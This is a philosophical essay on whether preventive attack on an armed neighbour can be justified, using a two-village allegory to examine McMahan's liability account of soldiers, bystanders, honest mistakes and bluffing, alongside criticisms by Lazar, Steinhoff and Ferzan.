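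McMahan applies the same reasoning to weapons that a state has no right to possess. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Suppose, though, that it had held some, in breach of the 1991 ceasefire that ended the Gulf War. The breach alone would not have justified a war, but the weapons would have been both evidence of a future attack and a means of carrying one out. On McMahan's account, possessing them might have made Iraq liable to preventive action.

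If a treaty limited each village in the valley to ten crossbows and the upper village secretly made sixty, the lower village could point to a wrong closely connected with the danger it feared. It would still have to show that an unjust attack was likely enough, and that exposing the breach or demanding inspections would not prevent it.

### Soldiers who know nothing of the plan

These arguments apply to people who plot or who commit some earlier offence, but the night raid would kill the guards. McMahan isolates the problem in a case he calls the *Unmobilized Military*. A country's leaders are planning to start an aggressive war in a year's time. Diplomacy would fail, and many more of the intended victims would die if they waited to defend themselves. The soldiers who will carry out the invasion are on their bases, doing ordinary peacetime training, and know nothing about the plan. Assassinating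 the leaders would not help, because a second group, whose members outsiders can't identify, would take power, see the killings as aggression and go to war. Only an attack on the soldiers would prevent the invasion.

McMahan argues that traditional just war theory, applied consistently, does not permit that attack, because a preventive war against soldiers training on their home base has no legitimate targets. The theory allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers in war, even when their own cause is unjust, because enemy soldiers threaten others. Civilians are not legitimate targets because they threaten nobody, and soldiers training on their home base threaten nobody either.

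McMahan argues that wearing a uniform is not enough to make a soldier a legitimate target. If it were, an American soldier who walked onto a Swedish army base and killed a Swedish soldier would not wrong him, when in fact this would be murder. A traditional theorist might reply that uniforms make people targets only in wartime. But then, McMahan answers, a government could strip foreign soldiers of their rights by declaring that its surprise attack was the first act of a war, which he calls "moral alchemy". The attacked government would have the same power, because its dead soldiers would have been legitimate targets if it fired back but murder victims if it kept the peace by diplomacy. It is hard to believe that a soldier's right not to be killed depends on what her government does after her death.

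In McMahan's own view, a person is liable to attack in war only if they are responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. Reliably predicting that someone will pose such a threat does not make them responsible for it. McMahan notes that during a long war with universal conscription, pupils in their last years of school will almost certainly be fighting soon, but nobody may kill them now. The fact that someone would obey an order to do wrong is not enough either. McMahan points out that Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most people would hurt a stranger if an apparently legitimate authority told them to, and most people are not liable to preventive attack.

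So there has to be something the soldiers have done, and McMahan finds it in their decision to join. According to McMahan, soldiers who know nothing of their government's plans can be liable to preventive attack when three conditions hold:

1. They chose to be in the military. Schoolchildren who will later receive call-up papers have made no such choice.
2. They would obey an order to fight. Soldiers who would refuse, or who will have left by then, are not going to threaten anyone.
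3. Their government will soon order them to fight an unjust war of aggression, unless somebody prevents it. Soldiers whose government has no such plan are not liable, however obedient they are.

In the original story, the guards joined freely and would probably obey an order to attack, but they are not liable because the elders don't intend to give one. If the elders are secretly planning to seize the pastures by force, the guards may be liable even if they know nothing about the plan.

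Joining matters because a recruit commits herself in advance to carry out other people's decisions. She usually swears an oath, and she knows the army punishes disobedience severely. McMahan knew a US army colonel who believed the Iraq war was unjust and despised the administration that started it, but said he would fight to the best of his ability if he had to go. If soldiers commonly refused to fight in unjust wars, a preventive attacker could no longer assume they would obey, and the case against them would be much weaker.

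None of these conditions requires the soldiers to be at fault. McMahan defends this with the case of the *conscientious driver*. A woman who maintains her car well and drives carefully sets out for the cinema. An event she could not have anticipated sends the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by killing her. She has done nothing wrong, but one of them must die. She chose an activity that everyone knows carries a small risk of killing an innocent person, while the pedestrian did nothing to create the danger. McMahan concludes that it is just for the pedestrian to kill her.

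Soldiers differ from the driver in three ways. McMahan thinks the case against soldiers is stronger in one respect, because they risk killing innocent people intentionally rather than by accident. But many soldiers joined under duress, which reduces their responsibility, whereas the driver went out for her own pleasure. The driver's car is also already heading for the pedestrian, while the soldiers would have to make another choice before they threatened anyone, so McMahan adds the condition that they would obey orders.

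He accepts that not everyone shares his judgment about the driver. Someone who thinks that she and the pedestrian are equally innocent will not see her careful drive to the cinema as a reason to favor the pedestrian. The case also leaves out the uncertainty that preventive attackers nearly always face. The pedestrian will die if he does nothing, but perhaps nobody will die if the lower village does nothing, so an argument about who should bear an unavoidable death has less force there.

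### Liability by bad luck

A related objection is that soldiers can become liable through bad luck alone. Suppose two women in neighbouring countries enlist for the same admirable reasons and serve in the same way, but one woman's government secretly decides to invade. On McMahan's account, that woman may become liable to preventive attack while the other does not, even though both made the same choices.

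McMahan accepts an even less comfortable result when he compares two armies. Soldiers in the first joined the army of a peaceful country, reasonably expecting that it would never order them to fight an unjust war, but its leaders are now plotting one. Soldiers in the second joined the army of a recent aggressor and had every reason to expect unjust orders, but its leaders have quietly given up aggression. On McMahan's view, only the soldiers in the first army are liable, even though they meant well. He calls this liability strict, meaning that it involves no fault.

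McMahan replies in his later essay that luck alone never makes anyone liable. The soldier also chose to join, knowing that armies sometimes fight unjust wars, and would obey the order when it came. This is true, but the woman across the border made the same choice and would obey too, so the difference between them is still luck. The better defence is that somebody has to bear the bad luck. If the soldiers keep their full protection from attack, the harm falls on people in the threatened country who had no part in creating the danger. The strength of that defence depends on the evidence that the plot is real and that there is no less harmful way to stop it.

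The would-be murderer might have changed his mind, but it was fair to deny him time to reconsider because he had wrongfully created the danger. This argument works less well for soldiers, who have not yet faced the choice. McMahan holds that a soldier who would refuse the order is not liable, but the attackers cannot know who would refuse, and perhaps the soldier doesn't know either. The man who is considering murder, by contrast, may be liable even if he would have decided against it, presumably because he is already at fault and the soldier is not.

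Some of the people who die in any large preventive attack will therefore not be liable. By the time an order to fight came, some soldiers would have retired, others would be ill, and a few might refuse. McMahan thinks that the attackers need not intend these deaths. He imagines a pilot about to bomb a large enemy force that has dressed a few civilian hostages in uniform. The pilot cannot tell the hostages from the soldiers, but he still has no reason to want them dead. Their deaths would be a side effect, which needs a lesser-evil justification. McMahan says the same about soldiers who would never have fought. His account fits the bombing of a crowd better than a raid in which the attacker kills sleeping soldiers one by one.

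### Too many people or too few

In *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a critique of McMahan's book *Killing in War*, Lazar (2010) argues that no test based on responsibility can give acceptable results. The test has to say how much responsibility makes a person liable to lethal force. If the threshold is high, requiring for example that the person be to blame, many soldiers on the unjust side will not be liable. Some believe what their government has told them, and others serve under threat of execution, as Iraqi conscripts did in both Gulf wars. Their enemies cannot tell who is to blame, so nobody could fight a war without wrongly killing many people. Lazar calls this result contingent pacifism, since it rules out just war in practice but not in theory.

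If the test requires very little, the soldiers are liable, but so are huge numbers of civilians. Taxpayers, voters, workers who supply an army and the maths teacher whose pupil becomes a gunner all contribute voluntarily to a war, and many soldiers contribute no more than they do. A Nimitz-class American aircraft carrier has a crew of over 5,500 but carries only sixty to eighty aircraft and about ten main weapons, so only a small proportion of the crew can directly threaten anyone. If a ship's cook is a legitimate target, it is hard to explain why a munitions worker is not. Lazar concludes that the test leads to something close to total war.

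Lazar takes one of his strongest examples from preventive attack. McMahan allows attackers to kill soldiers who are blameless and have not yet contributed to any threat, provided that their leaders are plotting an attack and nothing else will stop it. Lazar asks why civilians should have more protection than these soldiers when civilians do contribute to a war and are sometimes to blame for it.

McMahan offers two main answers in the book. The first is that a person's degree of responsibility limits how much harm to them can be justified. Lazar illustrates this with a thief who is trying to take a vase. The owner may break a bottle over his head if he is to blame, but if he is responsible without being to blame, she should tackle him instead, which hurts him less though it leaves her bruised. Similarly, killing most civilians may be disproportionate because they bear so little responsibility.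 Lazar objects that this would also protect soldiers who bear little responsibility. He adds that death, unlike bruises, cannot be divided among people. If ten soldiers each accept a 30 per cent chance of dying to spare others, about three will die.

McMahan's other answer is that attacks on civilians seldom help to win wars. Lazar replies with a hypothetical case. A country fighting off an aggressor can win a conventional war in which 20,000 people on its own side die, or it can win by attacking the aggressor's cities. Attacking the cities would kill 90,000 civilians, of whom 72,000 are adults who count as liable and 18,000 are children who do not. If the deaths of liable people do not count against an attack, the country should compare 20,000 deaths with 18,000 and attack the cities, a conclusion that almost everyone will think is wrong.

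McMahan later debated another critic, the philosopher Victor Tadros. In his contribution, *Individual Liability in War*, McMahan (2012) denied that ordinary work makes civilians liable. Almost everyone with a job contributes slightly to their state's ability to fight and, because economies depend on one another, to the strength of other states. If that were enough for liability, a war by one large economy would expose people all over the world to harm. McMahan concludes that people who are justified in working do not have to bear the side effects of a war just because they worked. This is a good defence of the maths teacher, but it is less clear why it would not also help the cook, or a recruit who had a good reason to join.

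Lazar's dilemma is most damaging to a theory of defence against actual invasions, because few people can accept that nobody may fight back. A demanding test of responsibility is much easier to accept for preventive attack. It would forbid nearly all preventive killing of soldiers, but the law already forbids preventive war, and most people would not regard this as a disaster. A less demanding test is as serious a problem for preventive attack as for defence against invasion, because anyone who lowers the requirement far enough to make sleeping guards legitimate targets needs to explain why the villagers who feed them are not.

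The demanding test might even be workable in the valley. Lazar's argument that soldiers cannot assess their enemies' responsibility relies on long-range weapons and split-second decisions. The people of the lower village have known many of the guards since childhood, and they may be able to find out which elders proposed seizing the pastures, who objected, and which guards agreed to take part. But if they can learn that much, they probably also have a less harmful option than killing people at night.

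### Leaders, guards, engineers and taxpayers

If liability depends on conduct and the builder is a group, the lower village has to ask what each person it would harm has done, rather than treat every member as a target. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that war is a relation between states rather than between individuals, and on such a view the plotting of a few leaders might make all their soldiers liable. McMahan rejects this because it makes people liable for belonging to a state that most of them never chose to join. The view would also make civilians targets, because they belong to the state as much as soldiers do.

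Liability is easiest to establish for leaders. Elders who propose and plan an unjust attack are to blame for raising their neighbours' risk, but an elder who argued against the plan throughout is not. The guilty elders' liability would not justify killing them, however, if doing so would only make their successors more determined to attack.

The liability of guards is a matter of degree. McMahan compares soldiers who joined the army of a peaceful democracy with soldiers who joined under a dictatorship that had recently attacked its neighbours. Neither group knows that its leaders are now planning a war. McMahan holds the dictatorship's soldiers more responsible because they had more reason to expect unjust orders. A threat barely grave enough to justify attacking them would therefore not justify attacking the democracy's soldiers. According to McMahan, conscripts bear very little responsibility,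 and people whom the army took by force, with no real choice, bear none.

In the valley, a guard who joined after the elders had driven one neighbour off its land would be in a much worse position than one who joined after the bandits' second raid. The guard who joined after the raid may also appeal to her good reasons for joining. And a guard who would never march on the lower village may look like a threat without being one.

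Engineers are harder to classify because some contribute more to a threat than the soldiers do, often without knowing how others will use their work. In Lazar's example, a gunsmith legally sells a gun to a man who then uses it to attack his former boss. The gunsmith is not to blame, but on McMahan's account she bears some responsibility because she chose to sell a dangerous object. Lazar points out that this responsibility might permit the boss to use her as a shield, which he thinks few people would accept.

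McMahan is less troubled by a case that Tadros devised. An inventor builds a huge remote-controlled aircraft with untested technology and flies it over an inhabited area. It is about to crash into a bystander, who can save himself only by diverting it into the inventor. McMahan thinks the bystander may divert it, because the inventor designed and launched the aircraft and exposed people below to the danger.

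The upper village's crossbow-maker is more like the gunsmith if she made the weapons to stop bandits and knows of no other plan. Killing her would not remove any crossbows from the armoury. She would be more like the inventor if she were building a siege engine that she knew the elders meant to use on the lower village, and that nobody else could finish. She would then be taking part in the plot, and killing her might prevent the attack.

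Taxpayers and other ordinary supporters are the least plausible targets. McMahan allows that people who have profited from an unjust war may have to give up their gains to benefit its victims, but he holds that profiting alone does not make them liable to anything more. He also supposes, for the sake of argument, that citizens have a duty to oppose their own state's unjust war. Those who neglected this duty might become liable to some harm as a side effect of military action, in proportion to the seriousness of the neglect. A farmer who gives a sack of grain each month to feed the watch has done far less to become liable than those citizens, especially while the watch is only guarding the pass.

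The lower village might avoid many of these questions by attacking things instead of people. McMahan notes that when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, it targeted a building and timed the raid to minimize casualties. Burning an empty armoury would need a much weaker justification than killing the guards who sleep there. But it would still need one, since the villagers own the weapons and would have none left if the bandits came back the following week.

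## Does a protective purpose keep the builder immune?

The upper village can also answer its accusers by pointing to what the armoury is for. It made the spears to stop bandits, and it will never turn them on anyone who leaves it in peace. If that is true, the lower village seems to have nothing to defend itself against. The answer amounts to a short argument:

1. People have a right of defence against a builder only if the builder threatens to harm someone wrongfully.
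2. The upper village will use force only against people who are wrongfully attacking it.
3. Force against those attackers does not wrong them, because they have made themselves liable to it.
4. So the upper village threatens nobody wrongfully, and nobody has a right of defence against it.

The bandits fear the armoury more than anyone else does, but they have no legitimate complaint about it. Burning it to make their next raid safer would be the start of that raid. Grotius took the same view of wars. *Rights, Liability, and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (Steinhoff 2012) quotes a passage in which Grotius denies that people who have given others just cause to attack them may lawfully fight back. Grotius compares them to a criminal who claims self-defence against the officers arresting him.

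The argument holds only if the builder will limit its use of force. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower. Angela is in the wrong, but killing her would be disproportionate. Similarly, if the guards intend to shoot boys for stealing apples, they threaten the boys with far more harm than the boys are liable to. The upper village must therefore promise to use only necessary and proportionate force, and only against wrongful attackers.

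The argument also depends on what the upper village *will* do, and a good purpose is only evidence of that. A kindly village fails the test if it will one day shoot innocent people, and a village that despises its neighbours passes if it will never attack them.

### Protecting other people

Suppose the upper village also promises to guard a hamlet of charcoal burners across the river, whom men from the lower village have sometimes robbed. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that others may defend a person in the same cases in which he may defend himself. If a robber has lost his right not to be stopped by force, it shouldn't matter who stops him. The robbers have no more complaint against the guards than against an armed charcoal burner.

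Several philosophers add that the people being protected must consent, or at least not refuse. The charcoal burners might refuse because they expect a fight to burn down their huts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who is beating his five adult children. Four of them refuse a neighbour's help and one accepts it. Most people think the neighbour may use force to protect the one who accepts.

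Refusals matter more when a rescue would also kill a bystander. Suppose that saving five people would justify killing one bystander as a side effect, but saving four would not. On one view, a rescuer may not count the benefit to anyone who has refused rescue, so if one of the five refuses, the rescue is wrong. On that view, a guardian that ignored refusals could wrongfully threaten bystanders even if it acted only to protect people.

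### Honest mistakes about who is attacking

A builder that guards other people also has to judge quarrels without having seen how they began. Men carrying sacks out of the hamlet may be thieves, or they may be collecting a debt. If the guards sincerely mistake honest men for robbers and shoot them, they kill innocent people for a protective purpose.

Philosophers study this problem with the case of a householder who hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who doesn't know about the escape, rings her bell to ask for a telephone because his car has broken down outside. She takes aim at him. He has done nothing to lose his rights, and she is not to blame for thinking he has.

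Most writers want to say that the twin may defend himself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several explanations of why. McMahan holds that the householder is liable because she is responsible for a threat that is in fact unjust. Philosophers who think liability requires blame have to deny that she is liable. Jonathan Quong agrees with McMahan that she is liable, but on the ground that she treats the twin as if he lacked a right that he has. Quong does not think this is true of McMahan's careful driver, who never assumes that the pedestrian has lost any rights. His reason applies directly to protective builders, because they use force on the assumption that their targets have lost a right.

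In a harder version, the escaped man murders children and the householder has a child indoors. Given her evidence, she is required to shoot, not just permitted to, and it seems unfair for her to lose her right to life by doing what appears to be her duty. The guards who promised to protect the charcoal burners are in much the same position. But the twin has only rung a doorbell, and making him bear the harm from her mistake would be at least as unfair.

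A gun is already pointing at the twin, whereas a preventive attacker acts before the mistake has happened. Suppose the lower villagers plan to walk up the road with torches on midsummer night, and the guards would take them for raiders and shoot. The villagers can send somebody up beforehand to explain the festival. Because the guards do not want to kill innocent people, the explanation will probably stop them, and the necessity condition requires the villagers to try it before using force. Honest mistakes are therefore a poor basis for a preventive attack unless the builder refuses to listen, which is the builder's own act.

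### Threats with conditions attached

A builder may also announce what it will punish. The upper village might warn that it will shoot anyone who climbs into the armoury at night with a weapon, or anyone in the lower village who builds a wall. People can stay safe from either threat by complying. But nobody has a right to break into the armoury, while the people of the lower village presumably have a right to build a wall on their own land. The threat about the wall is like a mugger's demand for a purse, because it makes people give up something they have a right to in order to stay safe.

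A mugger's victim can usually save her life by handing over the purse, but killing the mugger may still be necessary and proportionate, even though a purse is worth much less than a life. He is willing to kill for something he has no claim to, and that weakens his own claim to protection. If the option of giving in always ruled out defence, people could take whatever they liked by threatening to kill for it.

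How much a defender would lose by giving in still matters. If the victim can hand over a little money and be certain that the mugger will leave, many people would hesitate to let her kill him. The lower village would lose much more by giving up the wall, because it would be even less able to resist the next demand.

The elders might believe that a wall would shelter raiders and regard their ban as defensive. If the lower village has a right to the wall, killing people to enforce the ban would still be wrongful. Those who made the threat and would carry it out could then be liable to defensive force, though perhaps not yet to a night raid. The lower village could first protest, or start building and see whether the elders would carry out the threat.

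Such threats are harder to judge when the villages disagree about who has the right. If both sincerely claim the north pasture, the guards may regard a shepherd as a wrongful attacker as soon as his sheep cross the boundary that the upper village recognises. Their promise to use force only against wrongdoers then gives him very little protection. Kant worried about this among neighbours without a judge, because even decent people act on their own opinion of what is right.

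### When the purpose changes or the armoury changes hands

The village may still have the spears after its purpose in making them has changed. If the elders themselves decide to seize the lower pastures, their protective purpose no longer excuses them, and on McMahan's account they may become liable when they form that intention. Until then, the possibility that they might change their minds does not make them liable, because it is not something they have done.

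If the elders stay peaceful but worse people replace them, it is less clear what the elders are responsible for. Steinhoff describes Bob, who sells a rifle to an assassin knowing that the assassin intends to murder an innocent person. Bob is liable to defensive force, but a seller who provides ammunition without knowing about the murder is not.

Steinhoff also discusses an example of McMahan's, in which you can save yourself from a murderer only by killing his mother. She chose to have a child, and any child has some tiny chance of becoming a murderer, but hardly anyone would call her liable. McMahan admits it is not obvious why. Steinhoff answers that the mother is neither taking part in the attack nor culpably contributing to it.

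Elders who retire and later see a worse council take over are much like the mother. Elders who hand the armoury keys to someone who has told them he means to massacre the lower village are like Bob. Elders who leave the armoury unlocked when they know that several hotheads want a war are a less clear case. In each case, their liability depends on how they dealt with misuse they could foresee.

The guards are in a different position because they would carry out the new council's orders. McMahan's conditions do not seem to require that the unjust order come from the people now in charge. If a faction is about to seize the council and send the guards down the valley, the guards may be liable while the peaceful elders are still in office. But if the lower village fears only that some future council might be worse, it has no grounds to think such an order is coming.

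### Recruits who join for noble reasons

Many of the guards joined after the raids because they wanted to protect people, and it is hard to see how that could make them lose a right. McMahan takes this objection seriously. Someone who enlists at great personal risk to protect innocent people has a positive moral reason to do so, whereas the careful driver was merely permitted to go to the cinema.

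McMahan (2008), in *Debate*, draws the same contrast using an ambulance driver taking a critically ill patient to hospital. He calls conduct *justified* only if there is a significant moral reason for it, and argues that such justification, unlike mere permission, defeats liability to defensive force.

A build-up can also be permitted without being justified. Suppose bandits had never come to the valley and the upper village had made its crossbows only for sport. If the crossbows later put the lower village in serious danger, the upper village could not claim that it had armed to save lives.

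Some risk from owning crossbows would still not be enough to make them liable. As McMahan points out, every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and nobody thinks pedestrians may therefore kill drivers preventively. How high the risk must be to make a driver liable depends on what she is doing. A careful driver becomes liable only if she is very likely to kill someone. A reckless driver can become liable at a lower probability, and a driver who is trying to hit a pedestrian is liable even if she will probably miss.

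The raids gave the upper village a positive reason to arm, but on McMahan's view this does not necessarily exempt its guards from liability. He thinks that even noble recruits can be liable if their government is in fact about to order an unjust war. Joining the army, or remaining in it, is then justified on their evidence but not on the facts, as it was for the young woman who joined the watch while the elders were secretly plotting.

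This argument is rather quick. Suppose a guard helps save thirty people from bandits over several years, and the elders then order an attack in which she will kill one innocent person. Her decision to join may have been right even in light of all the facts. It is easier to argue that she should leave before the attack, which may be why McMahan mentions remaining in the army as well as joining it. But if she doesn't know about the plan, she doesn't know she has a reason to leave. If she is liable, it is because someone has to bear the danger, and her good record does not make the coming attack less unjust.

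Steinhoff rejects McMahan's judgment about the careful driver. He argues that once the car is out of control, the car is the threat, and the pedestrian would be no safer if the driver vanished. He then imagines that she is a taxi driver, called by a tired hiker who is standing near the pedestrian. Calling a taxi also carries a slight risk that somebody will be run over. If knowingly taking such a risk makes a person liable, the pedestrian may save himself by throwing the hiker in front of the car. Steinhoff reports that McMahan admitted in correspondence that his account implied this and that the implication was counter-intuitive, but thought the driver's intervening action made a decisive difference. If Steinhoff is right, enlisting in good faith is not enough to make the guards liable before they have taken part in anything unjust.

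### Justified defence that endangers bystanders

Even guards who always identify their enemies correctly may kill innocent people. Suppose the bandits return in force, and the guards can save dozens of villagers only by starting a rockslide that will also crush two shepherds from the lower village. The number of lives at stake gives the guards a lesser-evil justification. One of the shepherds, who has a bow, sees them levering the rocks loose.

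Steinhoff thinks the guards are liable to attack because they are about to violate the shepherds' right not to be killed, and having a good reason to kill the shepherds does not make it any less of a wrong to them. He infers that many soldiers with a just cause are liable too, since such soldiers often kill civilians as a side effect.

McMahan disagrees. He thinks defence is a matter of distributing unavoidable harm justly, and sees no reason why justice should direct that harm at people who are doing what morality gives them strong reason to do. He compares two groups of soldiers who are equally likely to kill the same number of civilians as a side effect. One group is fighting in a just war now, and the other is at a distant base and will join an unjust war in a week. He holds that only the soldiers at the base are liable, even though their threat is less immediate. On his view, a just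 cause can therefore keep people from being liable even when they pose a present danger to bystanders.

The two men also disagree about what compensation shows. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a snowstorm breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to avoid freezing. The hiker owes the owner compensation, but McMahan denies that the owner would have had a right to keep him out by force. In his later chapter, McMahan discusses someone who steals spare insulin to save a diabetic in a coma. McMahan concedes that the thief may have to pay for the insulin, so justification does not exclude every kind of liability. But he thinks justification may still exclude liability to defensive force.

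Steinhoff replies that the cabin owner could defend the furniture with lethal force if he could not survive without it. He also argues that bystanders can claim compensation from justified bombers who injure them, while the bombers can't claim any for injuries they suffer when the bystanders fight back. He concludes from this that the bombers wrong the bystanders, but the bystanders don't wrong the bombers by fighting back.

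The revised cabin case is much more like the rockslide case than the original is, and it strongly supports the view that the shepherd may shoot. It does not show that the guards have lost their rights, because people may sometimes be allowed to resist an attacker who keeps his rights. In 2008 McMahan accepted that innocent bystanders may sometimes do this. In another case, a rescuer is about to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and toward one person, whom it will kill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McMahan later held that this person may jam the switch but may not kill the rescuer. Helen Frowe thinks the person may not even jam the switch, since morality requires the rescuer to save the five.

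McMahan's exemption is also weaker when the builder could easily have refrained, since he admits that the case for it is less compelling if the justified act is optional rather than required. Guards who start the rockslide to save dozens of lives have a much stronger claim to exemption than guards who start it to recover stolen cattle, if recovering cattle could justify a rockslide at all.

Steinhoff's view is less useful to the lower village than it first appears. McMahan challenged him with a case in which Anthony attacks Barbara and her two friends, and her only defence is a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Steinhoff answers that people close to the bystander may have a right to stop her, but Anthony does not, because he forced her to choose. By the same reasoning, the bandits in the valley cannot use the shepherds' deaths as a reason to attack the guards.

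Steinhoff also says that imposing a small enough risk is not unjust, and uses this to explain why ordinary drivers are not liable. The risk from guards who own crowbars and might someday need to start a rockslide is plausibly small enough too. So the shepherd may have a right to shoot the guards when they start to move the rocks, but it does not follow that his village had a right to kill them in bed the previous autumn.

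### What the probabilities change

A larger example shows how liability, intention and uncertainty combine. Suppose that a strike on a country's military base would certainly kill 1,000 people. If nobody strikes, there is a 2 per cent chance that the country will later use the weapons stored there to kill 20,000 innocent people. Assume too that the strike would remove this danger completely. The expected number of deaths without a strike is:

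0.02 × 20,000 = 400

If none of the 1,000 people is liable, the strike needs a lesser-evil justification. It fails because it kills more people than it can be expected to save. If the chance of the massacre is 10 per cent, the expected number of deaths is:

0.10 × 20,000 = 2,000

This is twice as many as the strike would kill, but the verdict still depends on who dies and whether the attackers intend to kill them. The table shows how McMahan's standards apply to several versions of the case.

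| People the strike would kill | 2 per cent chance: 400 expected deaths averted | 10 per cent chance: 2,000 expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 non-liable people, killed intentionally | Fails | Passes only if two to one is a substantial margin |
| 1,000 non-liable people, killed as a side effect | Fails | May pass, because more are saved than killed |
| 800 liable people, and 200 non-liable people killed as a side effect | May pass for the 200, if killing the 800 is proportionate | Passes more easily for the 200, but the same question remains about the 800 |
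| 1,000 liable people | Need not save more than it kills, but may well be disproportionate | Stronger case, especially if the people killed are culpable |

If attackers who kill intentionally had to save five people for each person they killed, the probability of the massacre would have to be at least 25 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the margin must be large even when the deaths are a side effect, so a strike at 10 per cent might be unjustified in that case too.

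Intention matters even when the same 1,000 people would die either way. Attackers might bomb the weapons, foreseeing that workers nearby will die, or they might bomb the workers because the weapons are useless without them. At 10 per cent, bombing the weapons might be justified even though bombing the workers would not be.

When people are liable, their deaths do not count in the lesser-evil comparison, but the harm to each of them must still be proportionate. If all 1,000 are equally responsible for the danger, killing each one averts two expected deaths at a 10 per cent risk of massacre, but only 0.4 at 2 per cent. Averting two expected deaths might justify killing someone who is plotting the massacre, but averting 0.4 seems much less likely to justify killing a recruit who enlisted in good faith.

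But the attackers may not know whether anyone is liable. Suppose that everyone at the base is a noble recruit, who is liable only if an unjust order is coming, and that the chance of such an order is 10 per cent. There is then a 90 per cent chance that the strike will save nobody and kill 1,000 people who are not liable. The expected number of non-liable deaths is 900, only 100 fewer than if the attackers had assumed that nobody was liable. To rely on the recruits' liability, the attackers need strong evidence that the order is coming.

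The weapons' protective use also affects the calculation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amanda attacks Valerie, who is about to save Billy's life. The attack will only break Valerie's finger, but it will also prevent the rescue. It seems plausible that Valerie may use more force than a broken finger alone would justify, because Billy's life is at stake.

By the same reasoning, attackers who destroy weapons that protect people should count the lives those weapons would have saved. If the weapons at the base would have saved an expected 1,500 people from other aggressors, the strike results in 2,500 expected deaths and prevents 2,000 if the massacre had a 10 per cent chance of happening. Leaving people unprotected is perhaps less serious than killing them directly, but the attackers can't ignore it.

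The upper village's protective purpose therefore fully answers any objection from the bandits, and it gives everyone else a reason to want the guards alive. But it does not make the guards immune if they are about to serve in an unjust attack, and it gives them no right to enforce demands that their neighbours are entitled to refuse. If the guards are not going to do either, they keep their right not to be attacked, even though the lower village may have no way to confirm their intentions.

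## What if the builder is harmless but looks dangerous?

Suppose the elders don't plan to attack anyone, and the guards would refuse to march on the lower village even if ordered to. The guards still look like an army in training to the villagers below. They chose to join, and they could have guessed how forty people with spears and crossbows would look to neighbours who own a few hunting bows. The lower village might argue that people who make themselves look dangerous should bear the harm when others mistake them for a threat.

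### The actor in the mask

McMahan tests this argument with a story. A man loves the terror of horror films, so as a treat his friends pay a powerfully built actor to put on a leather mask and pretend, as realistically as he can, to be about to murder him. They plan to come out of hiding and explain just before the fatal blow. But the fan has a pistol in his pocket. When the actor appears, the fan reasonably believes that he is about to die, and he shoots the actor dead before the man has said a word.

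One can argue that the actor had made himself liable. Suppose an armed stranger arrives who knows the whole story. He can kill the fan to save the actor, or stand by while the fan shoots. The fan has mistakenly decided to kill, but the actor bears more of the responsibility because he knowingly caused that mistake. If one of them has to die, the stranger should let it be the actor.

McMahan finds it hard to believe that someone who threatens nobody could become liable to be killed just by trying to frighten a person, however reckless the attempt. He thinks that if the idea is credible at all, it is because the actor was culpable. He leaves the actor's case slightly open because he had argued in earlier work that culpability alone can make someone liable to be killed in another person's defence. The stranger's choice doesn't settle whether the actor is liable either. A swimmer who can rescue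 only one of two drowning people may reasonably pick the one who didn't overturn the boat, but that doesn't mean the other has lost his right not to be killed.

A soldier who joined an army on good evidence that it would fight only just wars, and who would not fight in an unjust one, is neither culpable nor threatening. McMahan finds it even harder to believe that such a soldier is liable, and he calls responsibility for looking dangerous "at best a weak basis" for liability. On this view, the harmless guards keep their right not to be attacked.

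McMahan suggests that although an attack would wrong these soldiers, looking dangerous may still deprive them of the right to kill their attackers in self-defence. On this view, they helped cause the attackers' mistake, so they must bear the resulting harm rather than shift it to the people they misled. This is a severe demand, since a guard who woke to find a raider standing over her would have to let him kill her, even though he was wronging her and she had done nothing to deserve it.

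But McMahan sets a condition that the valley doesn't meet. The attackers must be fully justified in believing that the soldiers will soon be ordered to fight in an unjust war and will obey. In his example, the leaders really are plotting, and the attackers are wrong only about what this soldier would do. She made it reasonable to expect her obedience by enlisting. The upper village's guards also gave others reason to expect their obedience, but they gave nobody reason to think that an unjust order was coming. If the lower village has only guessed at a plot, the guards may defend themselves.

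McMahan also suggests that an attack wrongs such soldiers less than it would wrong people who had done nothing to look dangerous, so their deaths may count for less in judging whether the attack is proportionate. Of the possible effects, this one could do the most to permit a raid, although it sounds the mildest. The night raid failed the lesser-evil standard because it would kill as many people as it could be expected to save. If each guard's death counted for half, the lives saved would count for twice as much as the lives taken. But McMahan gives no fraction, and he has in mind attackers whose evidence already seems to justify the attack. A one in ten chance of massacre does not justify the raid when the guards' lives count fully. Discounting their lives to justify it would be circular, because the discount applies only if the attack already seems justified.

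He offers both suggestions tentatively. He says each may depend on how freely the soldiers joined and stayed, because someone who enlisted under great pressure is less responsible for looking dangerous to the enemy.

### Bluffing and arming honestly

In *The Bluff* (2017), the legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan takes a harder line on people who pretend. She discusses Ike, who fakes an attack on a clerk. Ferzan argues that Ike loses the same rights as a real attacker would, although leading theories of self-defence imply that he loses none, because there is no threat to avert. She compares him with someone who makes a promise without meaning to keep it. The promise still binds, she argues, because a person who culpably leads others to believe that he has changed his rights or duties does change them. She thinks the same holds for insincere consent and for pretending to abandon one's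 property.

Two limits in her account matter for builders. First, Ike forfeits his rights only to people who believe the attack is real because of what he did, so a friend who knows that Ike is bluffing gains no permission to shoot him. Second, when one person tricks another into thinking that a third has consented to something, the third person loses no rights. If elders staged a fake advance down the lower road and told their guards it was a rehearsal for the midsummer festival, the same reasoning would protect the guards' rights, though the elders might forfeit theirs.

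On McMahan's view, liability exists to avert harm, and shooting Ike averts none. Ferzan's main aim is only to prove that Ike has lost his rights, which leaves open whether harming him is permissible all things considered. She suggests that Ike might be allowed to do the clerk some very minor harm to save his own life, but she would say the same of a real attacker.

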